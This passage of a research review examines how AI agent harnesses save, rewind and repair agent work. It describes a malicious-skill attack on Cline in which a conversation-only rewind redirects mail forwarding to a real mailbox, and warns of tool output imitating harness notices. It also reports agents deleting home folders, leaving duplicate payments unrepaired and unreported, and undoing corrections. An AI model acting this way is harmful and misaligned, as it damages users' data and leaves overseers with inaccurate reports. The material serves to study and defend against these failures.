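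The inconsistent saved states come closest to a conversation that doesn't match its files. All 489 cases came from Hermes and Cline, the two systems that can restore files and conversation to different points, and they occurred in about 70% of those systems' runs. In Hermes, they can arise whenever the user returns to an older checkpoint. The paper doesn't specify which of Cline's three restore options the tests used. A Cline user who always restores both files and conversation should see fewer mismatches than the Cline figure suggests.

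LangGraph and CrewAI had no inconsistent saved states because neither saves the workspace. Their problem, shown in the first column, is that they restored a record of the work without the files it described.

E2B had neither problem, though that wouldn't necessarily hold for a harness that keeps the conversation outside the sandbox.

The figure for different behaviour on replay should be read more generously, because many people rewind to get a different result. Divergence is dangerous, however, if an old approval or test result still applies to the new path. Wu and colleagues repeated the later steps three times and counted a case if the agent produced a different result that mattered to the task. They found that agents diverged most when the restored state left the next step, the conditions for success or the details of the environment unclear.

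Changes in the outside world may be more common in practice than in these tests, because a user might rewind days after the checkpoint, when colleagues and customers have had more time to change things. Forgotten external effects may also be more common in practice, because few of the tasks could produce them.

Wu and colleagues advise against using the table to rank the systems, because the systems save at different moments. For example, they say CrewAI has a zero in the third column because it saved its checkpoint at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on anything outside. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say it saved when a task finished.

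The counts seem accurate. The researchers inspected every case by hand, and 98.7% of the mismatches their software reported were real by their own definitions. The software missed almost none. But the 67.2% is not the share of rewinds that damage somebody's work. It counts mismatches at random checkpoints, which could cause harm but were not observed to. A person usually picks a checkpoint for a reason, and may notice the problem or never reach the step where it would do harm.

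To test whether the hazards could cause harm, the researchers picked 30 of the confirmed cases and built an attack around each. The attacker supplied a malicious skill, a set of instructions the agent follows. All 30 attacks worked, so an attacker can exploit such mismatches, but the test did not measure how often they cause harm by accident.

A separate attack on Cline shows how a conversation-only rewind can redirect an action the user has approved. An agent is moving email between systems and has access to a test mailbox and a real one. The mail service applies each new forwarding rule to whichever mailbox is selected.

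1. The agent selects the test mailbox, and Cline saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent creates a forwarding rule in the test mailbox.
3. It selects the real mailbox for a check that changes nothing.
4. A tool under the attacker's control returns an error, and the user restores only the task history.
5. The restored history shows the rule as still to be created, so the agent creates it again.

The mail service still has the real mailbox selected, so it starts forwarding real messages. Restoring the files as well wouldn't have helped, because the mail service stores the selection.

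### What users reported

Hapuarachchi surveyed 50 systems for evidence of how recovery features perform in real work, with a cutoff of November 9, 2026. The systems were 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-running agents, and 12 research systems. For each one, Hapuarachchi graded the public evidence for eight ways of recovering from trouble, such as rollback, human approval and logs.

In 128 cases, an identifiable person described using a recovery feature in a real run. Users reported a full recovery in 19 of these cases, a partial recovery in 54, and a failure in 45. The outcome was unclear in the other 10.

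| Way of recovering | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Reading logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, sandboxes and checks on the work | 39 | 3 |

Some rollback failures did users more harm than the original mistake. One user ran the undo command in the coding tool Aider to remove a bad edit, and lost their own uncommitted work too. In another tool, Kilo Code, reverting undid the main agent's edits but left those of its subagents. Users who resumed from a checkpoint typically had to delete leftover lock files by hand first, or found that the session had lost its settings.

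A Gemini CLI user chose "allow always" when a package installation got stuck, and the agent then ran a deletion command on the user's home folders. In other reports, interrupting the agent stopped a runaway loop.

Logs had the best record, with no outright failures. They let people work out what had happened and repair it. But the comparison with rollback isn't entirely fair, because people are more likely to report an undo command that deleted their work than a log that didn't help.

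The whole survey is biased toward failures, because in 98 of its 128 cases the only evidence from users was GitHub issues, where people mostly report problems. Hapuarachchi warns that the results are not failure rates and that successful recoveries probably go unreported.

Another limit is that the survey counts at most one outcome for each combination of system and recovery method. The 15 rollback reports therefore represent 15 systems, and a tool with thousands of successful rewinds has the same weight as one with a handful.

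Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, separately graded all 50 systems and agreed on 298 of 400 grades. Other AI agents settled the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final grade against the evidence. No second person graded the systems independently, so some judgments about what counts as a partial recovery could be wrong. But only one of the 15 rollback reports was graded a full recovery, so changing a few grades wouldn't make most of them successes.

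The survey's finding about outside effects depends less on who chose to complain. None of the 38 coding harnesses and runtimes offered compensation for actions that had already taken effect elsewhere. The nearest examples, Langflow and Letta, only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Researchers had tested compensation experimentally in three of the 12 research systems. But Hapuarachchi found no public reports of real-world use for 11 of the 12, including Atomix, which holds back emails until the agent's work is final.

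### How far can people rely on undo?

The 87.8% success rate with AgentRewind and the one full recovery in 15 public reports measure different things. The first is the share of tasks that an agent eventually completed when it had a carefully built joint rewind, kept notes and worked only on files. The second counts the reports in which a recovery feature fully repaired the run, and those reports are mostly complaints about a wide range of products. Neither number is the chance that a user's next rewind will work.

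The studies support relying on undo when the agent edits only files that the checkpoint covers and the tool restores the conversation to the same point. Going back can then rescue work that further repairs can't. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to let an agent attempt a large reorganisation of code, especially if the user has committed their own edits first.

The case for an undo button is much weaker when it restores only the conversation or only the files, so users can't judge its value without knowing what it restores.

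These results give no reason to skip approval for the migration or the email in the example session. AgentRewind can't reverse either one, and the survey found no coding harness that would compensate for them.

Calculating a true failure rate would require counting every rewind people attempt, including the successful ones nobody mentions. Harness developers are best placed to collect this data, but Hapuarachchi found that they rarely publish measurements of their own recovery features.

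## What keeps conversation and world in step, and what should the agent be told?

Developers can save the conversation and the world together, check after a restore that the two match, or tell the agent where they differ. They can also skip the rewind and have the agent correct its mistake with new actions.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save both together | Mismatches between the parts that the checkpoint covers | Time and storage for each checkpoint | External effects |
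| Check after restoring | Stale beliefs that a comparison or a reread can reveal | Rereading files and rerunning tests | Anything without a record to compare |
| Tell the agent | Gaps and errors in the agent's record | A little space in the context | The state of the world, and the risk that the model ignores the note |
| Correct the mistake with new actions | The mistake itself | More steps by the agent | Damage that no action can reverse |

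### Saving only what has changed

If a harness saved the whole machine after every tool call, it could always return to a matching conversation and machine state, but saving the memory of running programs is slow. Crab, the system from Wu, Chang and colleagues, avoids most of that work by detecting whether each step, meaning one model response and the tool calls that follow it, changed anything.

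The tool calls themselves don't reveal this. In the researchers' recordings, about 60% of calls were shell commands, and a command such as `python script.py` may edit files, start a server or only print a number. Crab therefore monitors the operating system:

1. When the agent sends its next request to the model, Crab takes this as a sign that the previous step's tool calls have finished.
2. Crab forwards the request and looks for changes since the last checkpoint, including altered files, programs that have started or stopped, and altered memory in programs that are still running.
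3. It saves the files, the running programs, both or neither, depending on what changed.
4. If the model's response arrives before the save is complete, Crab holds the response back so that the agent can't start another step too early.

Crab counts only lasting changes, so it ignores a helper program that starts and ends within one step. The researchers labelled 2,063 steps by hand and found that Crab had missed no changes to files or programs. It wrongly reported a file change in 2.3% of the steps that had none, but these errors led only to unnecessary saves.

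The parts of a checkpoint can date from different steps. If a step changed only files, Crab pairs the new copy of the files with its previous copy of the running programs, which is still accurate.

To test recovery, the researchers recorded 100 successful runs for each of three agents. They then replayed each run with one crash at a random point and checked whether the task still ended correctly.

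| What recovery restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Whatever Crab had saved | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring only the conversation gave the agent a full record of its work on a machine where the work no longer existed. Restoring the files as well was enough for SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks graded mainly on the final code. Many Terminal-Bench tasks also depend on programs that keep running, which this method doesn't restore.

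The replays followed a fixed script, so the agents couldn't notice the damage and respond. A smaller test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks compared replays with a live model. With the live model, the success rate of conversation-only recovery rose from 6% to 28%, but when recovery also restored the files, the rate fell from 48% to 34%. Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that agents may notice something is missing and try to fix it in ways that disturb the run further.

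Crab's runs took at most 1.9% longer than runs without a crash. Saving everything at every step made Claude Code's runs take 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one computer. Crab didn't need to save anything in up to 87% of steps.

A mismatch can arise even within the sandbox if the agent runs there. The agent's memory changes at every step, so Crab doesn't track it, and a restore may combine files from step 3 with an agent process from step 2. To fix this, Crab keeps every model request and response. When the restored agent repeats old requests, Crab returns the stored responses until the agent has caught up with the files.

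When the agent runs outside the sandbox, Crab logs each command before sending it to the sandbox, and reissues any command that a crash interrupted. Reissuing is safe for effects inside the sandbox, because the restore removes the command's partial changes, but not for external effects.

### When the files go back but programs keep running

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring the files without the running programs causes the same kind of mismatch, this time between the programs and the files. A running program can have file contents in its memory that are no longer on the disk, like the web service that loaded a timeout of 60. Similarly, a long-running Python session that imported send_invoice before the rewind can still call that function after the restored billing.py no longer contains it. A test run in that session could then pass using code that is no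 longer in the file.

DeltaBox restores files and programs together. It stores files in layers. At each checkpoint it freezes the current layer and puts later edits in a new one, so a rollback only has to switch layers. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program, so it can quickly start another from that copy. During a restore, the program can't continue until the files are back in place.

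This is fast because little changes between checkpoints. In the researchers' recordings, an average step altered about 12% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data.

| System | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model, so saving doesn't delay the agent. If DeltaBox has discarded the frozen copy to free memory, it restores from a copy on disk, which takes 9.29 milliseconds.

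Restore speed matters for automated searches that try many alternatives, but someone who rewinds once an hour wouldn't notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second. The searches in the test averaged about 28 restores each, and saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B but only 1–2% with DeltaBox.

For most users, what a rollback restores matters more. DeltaBox restores the task's repository and the agent's processes, but not files elsewhere in the virtual machine. Dong and colleagues also say that undoing writes to a remote database requires support from the service that runs it.

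### Restoring every part to the same point

Zhou and colleagues give an exact rule for which saved parts belong together. After k completed actions, the state of a run is

Pₖ = (Lₖ, Fₖ, Rₖ)

where L is the conversation, F the files and R the running programs. A restore has to use the same k for all three. A saved transcript covers only L. A Git commit covers part of F, because it can leave out installed packages and untracked files.

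Their system, Belayer, freezes the sandbox while it saves F and R. If either save fails, Belayer discards both and keeps the previous checkpoint. After a crash, it restores the checkpoint in a fresh sandbox, and the model chooses its next actions again. Belayer doesn't repeat the old actions automatically, because their effects may depend on the time or other conditions that have changed.

The researchers tested this by interrupting scripted sequences of six actions at random moments. In all 593 interrupted runs, the files and the program's memory ended up identical to those of an uninterrupted run. In 63 of these runs, no checkpoint was ready and the system had to start again.

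Belayer saves a checkpoint when

p × C ≥ O

Here p is the probability of a failure during a step, C is the time needed to redo the work since the last checkpoint, and O is the expected delay a checkpoint adds beyond the time already spent waiting for the model. If p is 1% and C is 300 seconds, a checkpoint saves an expected 3 seconds, so it is worthwhile if O is no more than 3 seconds.

This rule makes sense for crashes but not for rewinds that a user chooses. A user may want to return to the moment just before a bad edit, even if there would be little work to redo. A harness that offers rewinds should also save at every user message, as several coding tools already do.

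As Wu and colleagues point out, even the widest checkpoint doesn't include external services, so the harness still needs to check what it has restored.

### Checking what came back

Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the harness record identifiers for the saved environment, transcript and memory, and for the model server's cache. After a rollback, ordinary code can check that these identifiers belong together, without calling a model. The harness keeps the records in a separate store that the agent can't change, partly because a rollback removes part of the session's own history.

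Matching identifiers show that the harness loaded the right checkpoints, but those checkpoints may have missed some changes. In the earlier example where a shell command edited routes.py, Claude Code restored the conversation and the files to the same point, so their identifiers would match, but routes.py still contained the new function name. The harness could detect the leftover change by comparing hashes of all current files with hashes recorded at the end of turn 1. Zhou and colleagues' tests compared file paths, links and permissions as well as contents.

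The following procedure combines these checks:

1. Before the agent acts, note which point the conversation comes from and which point the files come from.
2. Compare the current files with the hashes recorded at the point where the conversation ends, and list any that differ.
3. Have the agent reread the listed files that it needs, and restart any program that loaded an old version.
4. Look up external effects in a log that the rewind didn't change, and ask the service about any whose outcome is uncertain.
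5. Disregard test results from a different version of the code or its environment, and run the tests again.
6. Check that any approval still applies to the next action, then either continue or stop and ask.

The table applies the procedure to the example session. In (c1, w3), the user has rewound only the conversation, and in (c3, w1), only the project files.

| Step | (c1, w3) | (c3, w1) |
|---|---|---|
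| 1. Note the two points | Conversation from turn 1, files from turn 3 | Conversation from turn 3, files from turn 1 |
| 2. Compare hashes | The settings file, billing.py and routes.py differ | The same three files differ |
| 3. Reread | The timeout is 60 and the function is send_invoice | The timeout is 30 and the function is send_bill |
| 4. Look up external effects | The migration and the email are missing from the conversation | The conversation correctly records both |
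| 5. Run the tests | The conversation contains no result | The 12 passes came from different code |
| 6. Decide | Don't repeat the migration or the email, and ask about any request based on the old values | Ask whether the user wants turn 2 redone, changed or left out |

Step 5 is necessary at (c1, w3) even if the harness kept the old test results elsewhere. Turn 3 changed no project files, so the current code is the code that passed. But the agent ran the migration after those tests, and nobody has tested the code with the new database structure. At (c3, w1), nobody has tested the older code with that structure either. In both cases the tests should use a copy of the database so they can't damage live data.

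Running tests can also leave caches and temporary files in the workspace. DeltaBox avoids this by saving a checkpoint before the tests and returning to it afterwards. It keeps the test result outside the restored state.

Step 6 is separate because, as Zhang and Liu argue, a suitable checkpoint doesn't make every next action safe. They also say tests of a recovery system need cases where stopping is the wrong decision, because otherwise a system that always stopped would get a perfect score.

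Rereading files and running tests take longer than the other checks. The agent can skip the rereading after a joint rewind if every hash matches.

### A clean context or a note?

Developers disagree about whether the agent should know that a rewind happened. If the harness removes the abandoned turn completely, the mistakes in that turn can't influence the agent. The Cursor user who reverted a turn to reword a request wanted this. But the agent also loses anything useful it learned there, along with its record of effects that survived the rewind.

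*Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case for keeping a note. It tested agents that could rewind in two puzzle games and two simulated environments. When an agent had only a basic prompt, being able to rewind slightly lowered its success rate in all four, for example from 35.0% to 34.2% in the simulated household.

They then trained a model both to rewind and to write itself a short note about each abandoned attempt. The reward for a note was

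r = v⁺ − v⁻

where v⁻ is the progress that the abandoned attempt made from the restored point, and v⁺ is the progress of the next attempt from the same point. If the first attempt completed one part of the task and the second completed three, the note earned a reward of 2. A bad note can therefore earn a reward if the next attempt goes well by luck, although this should matter less over many attempts.

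In Minesweeper, the trained model won 58.8% of games without rewinding and 63.5% with it. With up to three attempts guided by notes, it won 95.3%, compared with 70.8% for the best competing method under the same rules. The increase from 63.5% to 95.3% can't be attributed to the notes alone, because the model also had more attempts.

Notes also work unusually well in Minesweeper, because a rewind covers the squares again but doesn't move the mines. A note that says "there is a mine in the corner" is still true. In the example session, "the customer's server takes 50 seconds to respond" would also stay true after a rewind, but "the timeout is 60" might not. A note should keep facts about what the rewind didn't change, and drop or correct the rest.

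The AgentRewind results also favour notes, but notes can mislead, as when the RIR agent kept avoiding the right cloth. A note is safer if it records what the agent observed, such as "picking up the cloth failed while I was holding a towel", rather than a general rule such as "the cloth can't be used".

A clean context is the better choice if the rewind restored everything and the agent learned nothing useful from the abandoned turn. If an external effect survived, the agent needs a note about it, even if the user wants a fresh start. The note can describe the effect without the abandoned reasoning.

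### Do models act on what they are told?

*SecondChance* tested how much detail a notice needs. It collected 129 errors that agents had made on their own in customer service, simulated apps and other tasks that used software tools. It then restored the conversation and the environment to the moment just after each error and had twelve other models continue from there, varying what each one was told.

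| What the agent was told | Runs that corrected the error, of 1,437 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 |
| An earlier action was an error | 33 |
| Which action was the error | 33 |
| What the action changed, how to repair it and when to involve the user | 151 |

Pointing out the error barely helped, even when the notice identified the exact action. A repair plan increased corrections about fivefold. GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model tested, benefited more from short notices than the others did. In the customer service tasks, it corrected 24% of errors unaided, 29% with a notice, 37% when told which action was wrong, and 42% with a plan.

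These agents had to repair damage, which is harder than rereading a file, so the figures probably understate how often a model would act on a simple rewind notice. Liu and colleagues' alerts about changed files helped more, but mainly when the agent reread the file in response. Both results suggest a notice should include the agent's next step.

In a separate control, the harness corrected the error before the model continued. In 20 of 180 runs, the agent still undid the correction at least once. A files-only rewind carries a similar risk, because it also means that something other than the agent has changed the files.

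### What to put in the note

A good note covers what the rewind undid, what it didn't undo, and what the agent must check before acting. After the files-only rewind in the example, it could read:

> At 14:20 the user restored the project files to the end of turn 1. The timeout is 30 and the function is called send_bill again. The restore did not undo the migration on the live database or the email to the customer, so do not repeat either. The 12 passing tests ran on code that is no longer here. Read the settings file and billing.py before editing them, and run the tests before reporting the work complete. The user gave no reason for the restore, so ask before redoing the rename.

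The time lets the agent work out which earlier messages may be out of date. Saying that the user restored the files stops the agent from treating the change as a bug. The last sentence deals with the problem in the Cursor threads, where agents had to guess why the user had removed the code.

The harness should write the factual parts, because it has records of what it restored. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The model can add the lessons, since the harness has no record of why an approach failed.

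In *Give The Agent Context About Reversions (undos)*, a Cursor user suggested putting the notice near the end of the prompt or just before the user's message. That seems sensible because the notice would then come after all the messages it corrects.

Files and web pages can also contain text that looks like a notice from the harness, such as "the tests have already passed on the restored files". The harness has to label its own notices in a way that tool output can't imitate, so that the agent can tell them apart. Shah and Kathrotia recommend attaching source labels when a tool returns its result, because an attacker can write false labels into the text.

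### Correcting the mistake without rewinding

Forward repair means leaving the history as it is and correcting the mistake with new actions. Git's revert command does this for code by adding a new commit that reverses an earlier one. An agent that repairs its work this way keeps its record of the mistake, the correction and any external effects, and it doesn't need a checkpoint.

Suppose the user decides after turn 3 that the timeout should be 45. The agent can change the value with one edit. Rewinding the conversation and the files to turn 1 would also discard the rename and erase the agent's record of the migration and the email.

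*SecondChance* found that larger repairs often fail. A run counted as a complete recovery if the agent corrected the error, finished the task and damaged nothing else. In the customer service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error and follow the company's rules. GPT-6.1-sol did best, recovering completely in 16% of runs unaided and 27% with a repair plan.

The researchers proved that 15 of these 129 errors were impossible to fix. They found a working fix for 57, including 12 that no model ever corrected. On the fixable errors in the two sets of tasks that GPT-6.1-sol attempted, the best result with a plan was 54%.

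The type of error strongly affected whether it could be repaired. After an agent deleted a record in the simulated apps, the record was restored in only 2 of 60 runs, even with a repair plan. The researchers also identified exactly when repair became impossible for nine errors, and in all nine it was at the mistaken action itself. A checkpoint from before the action could still help in such cases if it included the data.

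An agent can also finish its task without repairing the damage. In the simulated apps, 84 runs passed the task's own test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. Users may not hear about such errors. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol reported the error to the user in 74% of its customer service runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%.

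Repairs can take a long time even when they succeed. Wu, Chang and colleagues examined a run in which an agent had to start a virtual machine. The agent spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing its own mistakes, and about three minutes of that went to a program that wouldn't stop and kept a network port occupied. They estimated that a rollback tool would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307. They calculated this from the recording, assuming the agent would have used the tool at the right moments.

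Forward repair is better than rewinding when the agent knows exactly what went wrong and can fix it in a few actions. It is also better when other people have since edited the files or relied on the result, because a rewind could erase their work. It is usually the only option for effects that have left the machine.

Rewinding is better when the damage is widespread or hard to identify, or when the agent has deleted something that only a checkpoint still contains. Many cases need both. If all of turn 2 in the example was a mistake, the user can restore the files, keep a note of the migration and the email, and have the agent send the customer a correction.
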